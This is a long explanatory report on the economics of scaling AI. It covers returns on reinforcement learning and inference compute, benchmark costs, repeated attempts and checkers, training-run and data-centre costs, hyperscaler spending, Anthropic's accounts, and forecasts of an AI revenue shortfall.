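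The two small reasoning models show almost the opposite. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, but made about a third as many errors because it declined to answer half of the questions. OpenAI used this pair to illustrate how accuracy alone can hide a difference in how often models guess. The models differ in other ways too, but a large increase in knowledge can't explain the drop in errors, since the share of correct answers fell.

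Search had the largest effect on correct answers. It raised GPT-4o's score from 38% to 90% without a larger model, although the search versions also had some extra training. It also nearly removed the advantage of size. GPT-4o mini answered only about 9% of the questions correctly without search, 29 points behind GPT-4o, but was 2 points behind when both used search.

SimpleQA is a favourable test for search, because its writers chose questions with a single answer that they could confirm on the web. Search helps less when sources disagree or the answer is in a private document. A model also still needs knowledge of its own. Jackson and colleagues point out that it has to interpret the terms and acronyms in a question to search for them efficiently, and has to detect that it lacks the answer before it will search at all.

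## What does more reinforcement learning and inference compute buy?

A model that can't look up an answer can sometimes work it out if it has enough tokens to reason with. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and have let them reason for longer. Researchers can isolate the effect of inference compute by testing the same model with different compute budgets. There is less evidence on reinforcement learning because companies rarely publish training curves for their leading models.

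### From larger models to longer answers

Pretraining compute grew about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to Ord's *The Scaling Series*. GPT-4.5 increased it another tenfold, but by then developers were turning to reinforcement learning, which took little compute at first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 100,000 GPU-hours of it (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). That was only 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI then used over ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

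A model learns less from each unit of compute in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, where every token of text provides a correction. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single signal about whether its final answer was right. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that the information gained per FLOP is less than a ten-thousandth of what pretraining provides.

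The main benefit of reinforcement learning so far may be that models can make use of much longer answers. Ord (2025) compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, from which Anthropic probably derived it. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But it could also use chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, and Ord attributes 82%, 63% and 92% of its total gain on three benchmarks to this longer reasoning.

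Those shares are partly arbitrary, since the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times the tokens without the training. The distinction still matters for the budget because a developer pays for training once, while an answer 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much each time it is generated.

### Charts that hide the price of each gain

OpenAI introduced o1 with two charts of its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. One plotted the scores against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. Both trends were straight lines only because the compute axes were logarithmic. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warns that this format makes poor returns look good.

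ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives revised prices of $26 per puzzle for the first result and $4,560 for the second. The gain of 11.8 percentage points therefore made each puzzle about 175 times as expensive. Paying a person to solve one would cost about $5.

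The table sets these results beside those for Claude Opus 4.8 from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The last column divides the extra spending by the extra puzzles solved:

| Model and setting | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost of each additional puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 | |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | about $38,000 |
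| Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 | |
| Opus 4.8, medium effort | 91.5% | $0.91 | $7 |
| Opus 4.8, high effort | 92.0% | $1.04 | $26 |
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 92.5% | $2.33 | $258 |

For each model, the last few puzzles cost by far the most. The final half-point gains are small enough to be chance, in which case the extra money bought nothing. But Opus 4.8 at low effort slightly beat o3-preview's best score for about a 6,800th of the cost. That saving came from better models and cheaper computing, so it isn't a return on inference compute.

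In January 2025, Ord guessed that AI would need somewhat less than six years to beat o3-preview's score at the price of human work. Within a year and a half, Opus 4.8 matched that score for less than a person would charge. By November 2026 the leading models had reached 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so this test can no longer show much about the value of extra effort.

On a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, a curve that shifts left means the new system gets the same results for a fixed fraction of the price. A steeper curve means each further gain multiplies the cost by less. A curve that levels off higher means the new system solves tasks that the old one couldn't solve at any budget. To see which of these has happened, you need results for both systems at overlapping budgets, and OpenAI didn't provide them for o1 and o3-preview.

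More reasoning can even lower the total cost. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 35.2% without reasoning, at a total cost of $49,791, and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. ARC Prize doesn't explain the saving, but a player who understands a game probably wastes fewer moves. Astra did better still when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, scoring 99.9% at high effort for $18,817.

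### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

In the o1 charts, multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, Ord reasons that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute (100 × 100).

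OpenAI's later chart for o3 supports this. The score rose from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold from early o1 to final o3. On a chart of performance against tokens, o3 also matched o1 using about a third of the tokens. Ten times the training therefore had about the same effect as three times the inference, as the estimate predicts.

To add pretraining to the comparison, Ord uses two earlier estimates, one of them from research on board games, that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute:

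| Type of compute | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% on AIME | Increase worth as much as 100 times the pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Even at these rates, reinforcement learning was good value while developers did little of it. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total cost of training by only about 9%. But xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI was already spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that one or two more cheap jumps might remain, and that later gains would have to come mostly from longer and more expensive answers.

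Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both the size of the problem and how long it will last. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts that don't show absolute amounts of compute, and better training methods can change those slopes. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was such a small part of the total cost. Longer answers raise inference costs, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost.

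Leading models also vary widely in how many tokens they use. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its Intelligence Index, though Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000.

The figure of 10,000 is therefore best read as measuring OpenAI's early methods on one mathematics test. Leading models have kept improving since Ord predicted the end of cheap gains, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI accepts Ord's more general point that hard tasks often need many steps, which users have to pay for each time.

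### A ceiling that moves

Khatri and colleagues ran controlled experiments on reinforcement learning that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They gave a model with 8 billion parameters some 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the average success rate. It followed an S-shaped curve:

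$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. In their largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

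Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 and a $B$ of about 2. With that $B$, training achieves 50% of the possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice as much compute, 94% at four times and 98.5% at eight times. A developer therefore gets nearly all of the possible gain within a few doublings of compute beyond $C_{\text{mid}}$, and further compute adds almost nothing.

The ceiling depends on the model, data and training method, though. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one set of runs. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised it. A larger model had a higher ceiling too, and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other changes, such as rescaling rewards differently, mostly affected how quickly the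 model approached its ceiling. A developer whose results have levelled off may therefore do better by changing the model, data or training method than by buying more compute.

These curves are much steeper than Ord's estimate implies. For a curve that runs from 0% to 100%, going from 20% to 80% takes $16^{1/B}$ times the compute. With a $B$ of 2, that is 4 times the compute, while Ord's estimate of 10,000 times would need a $B$ of only 0.3. The comparison is loose, because Khatri and colleagues measured progress towards the ceiling of one small model on problems like those it had trained on. Still, the gap suggests that the compute needed depends heavily on the model, the test and the method.

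A ceiling is also hard to locate before a run gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most researchers. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits as well as the S-curve, even though the line has no ceiling. Both predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the compute used for the fit, but did worse on programming and planning.

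### Many attempts at the same task

A user can also spend inference compute on several separate attempts at a task. What this buys depends on how many of them have to succeed. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chances that at least one succeeds, that all succeed and that a majority succeed are

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P_{\text{all}} = p^k, \qquad P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{k-i}$$

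where the last formula is for odd $k$:

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts | At least one succeeds | All succeed | Majority succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 99% | 8% | 68% |
| 60% | 25 | almost 100% | 0.0003% | 85% |
| 40% | 5 | 92% | 1% | 32% |
| 40% | 25 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 15% |

The same model can therefore look almost perfect or almost useless, depending on the measure. The first measure suits someone who can recognise a correct solution, and the second suits a company whose agent has to handle the same request properly every day. Voting suits questions with short answers that a program can compare. It selects the model's most common answer, so it helps when the model is right 60% of the time and hurts when it is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree. If the wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right one can still win with 40% of the votes.

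Real attempts aren't independent. If a model solves the same 60% of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, all three measures are 60% and repeating attempts wastes money.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that most models fall somewhere in between. They gave an open model up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts, compared with 43% for a single attempt by the best system at the time. If every problem had been equally hard and the attempts had been independent, five attempts would have been enough to reach 58%. The other 245 were mostly spent on problems that the model rarely or never solved.

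The gain averaged about 5 percentage points for each doubling of the number of attempts. At that rate, the first 5 points took one extra attempt per problem, while the last 5 took 125. Brown and colleagues found that on many tests the share of problems solved at least once rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, the same pattern as in the o1 charts.

### Newer models make better use of large budgets

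The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this with much larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT models on programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, between ten and a thousand times the usual limits, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it was told only that its answer had been saved.

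Larger token budgets helped a great deal on some tests and hardly at all on others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved programming results by about 25%. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against doctors' criteria, every model levelled off within its usual budget. In AISI's own cybersecurity tests, about 8% of tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve.

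Newer models usually gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, as AISI had already seen in earlier cybersecurity tests. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. Twenty times the tokens therefore lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, a much better return than on the last few ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

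The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because small budgets cut off the longest tasks first. Returns can therefore seem to flatten simply because a test's token limit is too low.

Comparing budgets within each model shows the effect of inference compute. It is less clear why newer models benefit more, because their developers also changed the training. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

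### What a dependable checker adds

A correct answer among 250 attempts isn't much use to someone who can't identify it. With a perfect checker, a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts needs about 460 attempts for a 99% chance of a confirmed solution. If further training raises its success rate to 10%, it needs only 44. Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts can therefore partly replace each other, but repetition and checking don't help with a task the model always fails.

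The checker has to be far more accurate than the model. If it accepts every right answer but also accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If a model is right 1% of the time and a checker accepts 1% of its wrong answers, an accepted answer has only a 50% chance of being right. More attempts don't improve those odds, because they produce more false acceptances along with more correct answers. Raising the chance to 99% requires a checker that accepts only about one wrong answer in 10,000.

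Mathematics has checkers that are this good. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that he found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says the model got ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by hand, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann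 Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed the proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

The number of false starts Claude made doesn't affect how certain the finished proof is. People only had to check that the short statement at the top really is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof assumes nothing beyond the accepted axioms. The checks for computer code are weaker, because a program can pass all its tests and still fail on a case nobody thought to test.

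Medical advice has no automatic checker like Lean. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. Those tests have marking criteria or known answers, but a patient with five different replies from a chatbot has neither. The patient could ask another model to choose, but it may share the first one's mistakes. The researchers also gave feedback on whether an answer was correct, which made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Users may not have that feedback, so results that rely on it may overstate what they would get on their own.

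### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. McFadyen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Gema and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues, as evidence that longer runs can reduce performance. In their own experiment, McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there.

More reasoning did not always improve GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. With ARC Prize's standard software, the model scored 35.2% without reasoning, 17.5% at low effort and 38.6% at medium effort. When the software preserved the model's earlier reasoning, low effort was slightly better than none. The drop at low effort may therefore have more to do with losing earlier reasoning between requests than with the reasoning itself.

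Smaller reversals are common near the top of the effort scale. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and maximum effort. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, maximum effort raised the score from 88.3% to 90.4%, but the model failed three public puzzles, out of 120, that it had solved at high effort. With so few puzzles, these failures could easily be due to chance.

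One possible cause of a real decline is that a model with time to reconsider can abandon a correct answer. If each extra round of reasoning corrected 10% of a model's wrong answers and changed 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, the first extra round would raise accuracy from 50% to 52.5% on hard questions but lower it from 80% to 78% on easy ones. With enough rounds, accuracy on both would end up at about 67%, so the model should keep reasoning about the hard questions and stop early on the easy ones.

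## What do training runs and data centres cost, and what do they earn?

Every training run and every extra round of reasoning uses chips that somebody has to buy or rent. Training GPT-4 cost $40 million or $800 million, depending on how you count. Most of the available figures come from company accounts or from estimates for commercial models. Developers change size, data and methods together, so we can't tell from their spending how much scale alone improves a model.

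### One training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of 41 leading models. A developer can use its chips again after a training run, so charging the run with their full price would overstate its cost. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Stanford, instead counted the value that the chips lost during the run and added the electricity. Chips lose value mainly because better ones keep arriving, and the study assumed a loss of about 28% a year. For a run that lasts a few months, this gives

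$$\text{hardware cost} \approx V \times \frac{H}{8{,}760} \times 0.32$$

where $V$ is the value of one chip at the start, including its share of the server and network, and $H$ is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss in the form that suits short periods. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips worth $30,000 each. The hardware is worth $600 million, but the run uses up only about $48 million of that.

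Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million in hardware wear and energy, while buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Averaged over the models in the study, renting chips from a cloud company costs about twice as much as hardware wear and energy. The $40 million is the better guide to the resources used in training, while the $800 million better indicates how much money a newcomer would have needed upfront.

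Costs measured this way grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to the end of 2023 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Cottier and colleagues calculated that the most expensive run would pass $1 billion by the start of 2027 if the trend continued. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. If costs grew from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, a run in November 2026 would cost about $1 billion at the older rate and about $4 billion at the newer one. Both figures are extrapolated from a single model, so they are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

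Training compute has grown about fivefold a year while the cost of a training run has grown about 3.5-fold, mainly because computation has become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023, which accounts for the difference (3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2). Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At these rates, a year of growth multiplies the cost of a run by 3.5 and lowers the reducible loss by about 22%, based on the 2022 Chinchilla constants.

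### Why the final run understates the bill

Before a developer trains the model it will release, it runs smaller experiments, generates synthetic data and trains models that never come out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how the money divides at three companies:

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
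|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each model's training compute into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price. The result is uncertain, especially for MiniMax, whose video model Hailuo 02 may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

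OpenAI spent about $500 million in total on all the models it trained for release, including GPT-4.5. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed in 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. That figure looks too high, at least for OpenAI.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. The newer shares imply that research spending is between 4 and 10 times the cost of the final runs. The two ranges measure slightly different things, because a year's research spending also covers basic research and abandoned models. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of compute than of spending.

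A scaling law relates loss to the compute of one training run, so an investment estimate based on it alone leaves out the rest of the research bill. If the run is a tenth of that bill, an improvement costs about ten times the estimate. But some of the other nine tenths pays for better methods, which make later runs cheaper for the same result.

A rival may skip much of this work by copying what succeeded elsewhere. If so, we would expect companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from data on three companies.

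### Research compute and customers' compute

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its compute that year was split about evenly between research and inference, so each cost roughly $8 billion. Inference costs rise with customer use, but paying customers cover at least part of them immediately. A developer pays for research compute before the resulting model is on sale, and recovers the money only if that model does well.

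Fast growth can therefore produce large losses even when every model pays for itself. Suppose each model earns twice its research cost in the following year, after the cost of serving customers, and the company quadruples its research spending until the third year (all amounts are invented and in billions of dollars):

| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on the next model | Result for the year |
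|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | +16 |

In year 3, the company's accounts would show a loss equal to its revenue, although no model has failed. But the newest model always accounts for most of the total spending. If the third model earned only $8 billion, the company would have spent $21 billion on three models and got back $18 billion, even though the first two earned twice what they cost.

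### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can use. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. Epoch AI separately estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The overall cost is closer to $30 billion when divided by total power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the electricity. Prices per gigawatt can therefore differ by half for the same equipment, depending on which measure of power is used.

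To compare the purchase with a yearly income, you have to spread its price over the life of the equipment and add the cost of the money tied up in it. Epoch AI's model puts the annual cost of a gigawatt of computing equipment at $8.5 billion, or nearly $1 million an hour. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of this, or 7%, under the model's assumptions about prices, use and cooling. An owner would therefore lose far more by leaving the chips idle than by paying a high price for power.

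The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful. It rises to about $13 billion if they last only three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. At the current rate of improvement, chips bought five years from now would do about seven times as much per dollar as today's, which would normally lead owners to retire the old ones well before they break.

In 2026, however, demand has kept up the price of existing chips. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of one xAI data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes an industry that can't buy enough compute to meet demand, even though each unit of computation is getting cheaper. It is therefore reasonable to assume that chips will have a long life as long as the shortage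 lasts. If demand levelled off while new data centres were still opening, that assumption could prove far too optimistic for older chips.

Getting enough power to one place is a bigger obstacle than paying for it. Quartz (2026) reported in May that companies expected to open five data centres of at least a gigawatt that year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Epoch AI's 2024 summary of the study by Cottier and colleagues, extrapolated that AI supercomputers would need gigawatt-scale power by 2029, but the largest data centres were already approaching a gigawatt by November 2026.

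A centre of this size takes about two years to build, so companies must commit the money before they know how good the models trained there will be or what customers will pay for them.

### Who pays for the building

The companies that own most of the largest data centres are known as hyperscalers, usually meaning Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows how quickly their capital expenditure has grown:

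| Year | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion |

Other totals for 2026 are somewhat lower. In July, FactSet (2026) expected more than $690 billion. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's forecast had risen from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July. Analysts were evidently revising their figures upwards all year, and companies' fiscal years don't all end in December.

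Hyperscalers' total spending overstates the cost of scaling large language models, because they also use their chips to choose advertisements and videos, and rent many of them to other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them.

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for construction out of their other businesses. Epoch AI finds that their capital expenditure is growing by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations is growing by 23%. On these trends, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point by June, while Microsoft wouldn't reach it until 2028. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital expenditure in the year to March 2026, down from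 about $26 billion a year earlier, although its operations brought in 30% more cash.

All five were still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over several years. A company can therefore report a profit while it pays out more cash than it receives, and it has to cover the difference with savings or new funding. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon sold bonds. According to the investment company PIMCO, hyperscalers have also promised $822 billion in future lease payments that don't yet appear on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February.

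Lenders may not supply such sums indefinitely. PIMCO says a recent wave of very large bond sales has started to test how much long-term AI debt investors are willing to hold. It sees less risk in loans secured on physical assets, which lenders could claim if a borrower failed to pay. Chips offer weaker protection because they lose value quickly.

Even if the money remains available, the present pace of growth would be hard to sustain. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, faster than the world's supply, so OpenAI took a growing share of it. Once the leading developers use most of the chips, their computing power can't grow faster than the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically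 speeds up economic growth. If growth in computing power slows, Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop, since even a constant budget adds new and better chips every year.

### Anthropic's accounts

The best public evidence on what a leading developer earns comes from Anthropic, which has published its accounts because it plans to sell shares on the stock market. The table combines results reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, with compute costs calculated from ratios published by the research company Sacra:

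| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | about $5.6 billion | about $9.9 billion |
| All operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% from one quarter to the next, but its compute costs rose by 77%. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. A 12% discount on that compute would have avoided the $567 million operating loss. Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

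The net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of how the business performed. About $21.9 billion of the loss came from an accounting change, mostly because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable.

Anthropic has also signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments. The commitments run for about two decades, so if spread evenly they would come to $45 billion a year, slightly more than the $40 billion a year Anthropic was already spending on compute. But the payments may be uneven, and most of Anthropic's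 customers can leave long before these commitments end.

### The case that revenue justifies the spending

Optimists point to how fast AI companies' revenue is growing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. Both companies were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster.

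Anthropic's losses have also shrunk relative to its sales. In December 2025, its optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. In the first nine months of 2026, its operating loss was about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33 billion. The two figures measure loss somewhat differently, but that difference is too small to explain the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the company as profitable, noting that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

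Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that its customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. Epoch AI concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic's expansion, that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on the growth of computing.

These companies have committed to costs that only make sense if they keep growing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. If it stayed at 47% for a year, revenue would still multiply by 4.7, slightly more than the fourfold yearly growth in the company's compute spending. If revenue growth slowed further, Anthropic would need to slow its spending too, which is harder when it has signed contracts years ahead.

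OpenAI's finances are tighter than Anthropic's. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than its annualised revenue in August. Over the longer term it plans to spend around $600 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Quartz (2026). Anthropic's accounts are therefore a poor guide to the whole industry, and may show one of its most successful companies at a favourable moment.

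### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

The research company Gartner (2026) estimates that owners of AI data centres together need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover announced capital expenditure, financing costs and a 12% return. Gartner forecasts that they will receive at most $3.6 trillion, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). Gartner warns that owners may have to write off more than $3.5 trillion of their investment if spending continues at its present pace.

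Gartner expects revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, but it expects no more than 30% of revenue to count towards the cost of the data centres. The rest goes to companies that sell applications and other services. If $3.6 trillion is 30% of the total, customers would spend about $12 trillion over the whole period, so the $4.4 trillion seems to be the figure for 2030 alone.

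Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, much more than 30%. That share can't apply to every company. If a software company pays Anthropic $20 of every $100 it charges its own customers, only about $12 of the $100 goes on compute. Gartner's lower share is plausible for an industry with many such companies, although a modest change to it would change the result by trillions of dollars. At 58%, data centres would receive about $7 trillion of the $12 trillion, and most of the gap would disappear.

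The 2030 deadline also makes the gap look larger. Gartner forecasts that yearly capital expenditure will approach $2 trillion by 2030. Chips installed that year would bring in revenue for several more years, but their full cost appears to be counted against revenue received by the end of 2030. Gartner thinks the end of 2032 is the earliest that owners could reach a 12% return. A company that earned a 6% return would miss the target without losing money.

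The $4.9 trillion is a shortfall against a target, not a forecast of losses. Closing it would require revenue to grow faster than Gartner expects. Large cloud companies could absorb disappointing returns with income from their other businesses. Gartner considers specialist companies that rent out AI chips more exposed because they have no other business.

### Errors and price wars

*Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) sets out an economic argument that Gary Marcus made in June 2026. Marcus, who had concluded in 2025 that scaling had failed to remove hallucinations, argues that huge investment has not removed the errors of language models or given any company a lasting technical advantage. Since the companies all build much the same product, they have to compete on price while paying for ever larger data centres. Marcus expects them to end up like airlines, with high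 costs, small margins and dependence on equipment that others make. Chips also lose their value much faster than the railways to which optimists compare them.

Marcus's argument combines a claim about reliability with a separate claim about profit. A company can make a lot of money from an unreliable model if nobody else has a better one, but could do poorly with a model that never made mistakes if four other companies sold it too. Persistent errors matter to his case mainly because the first company to eliminate them would have something its rivals couldn't offer.

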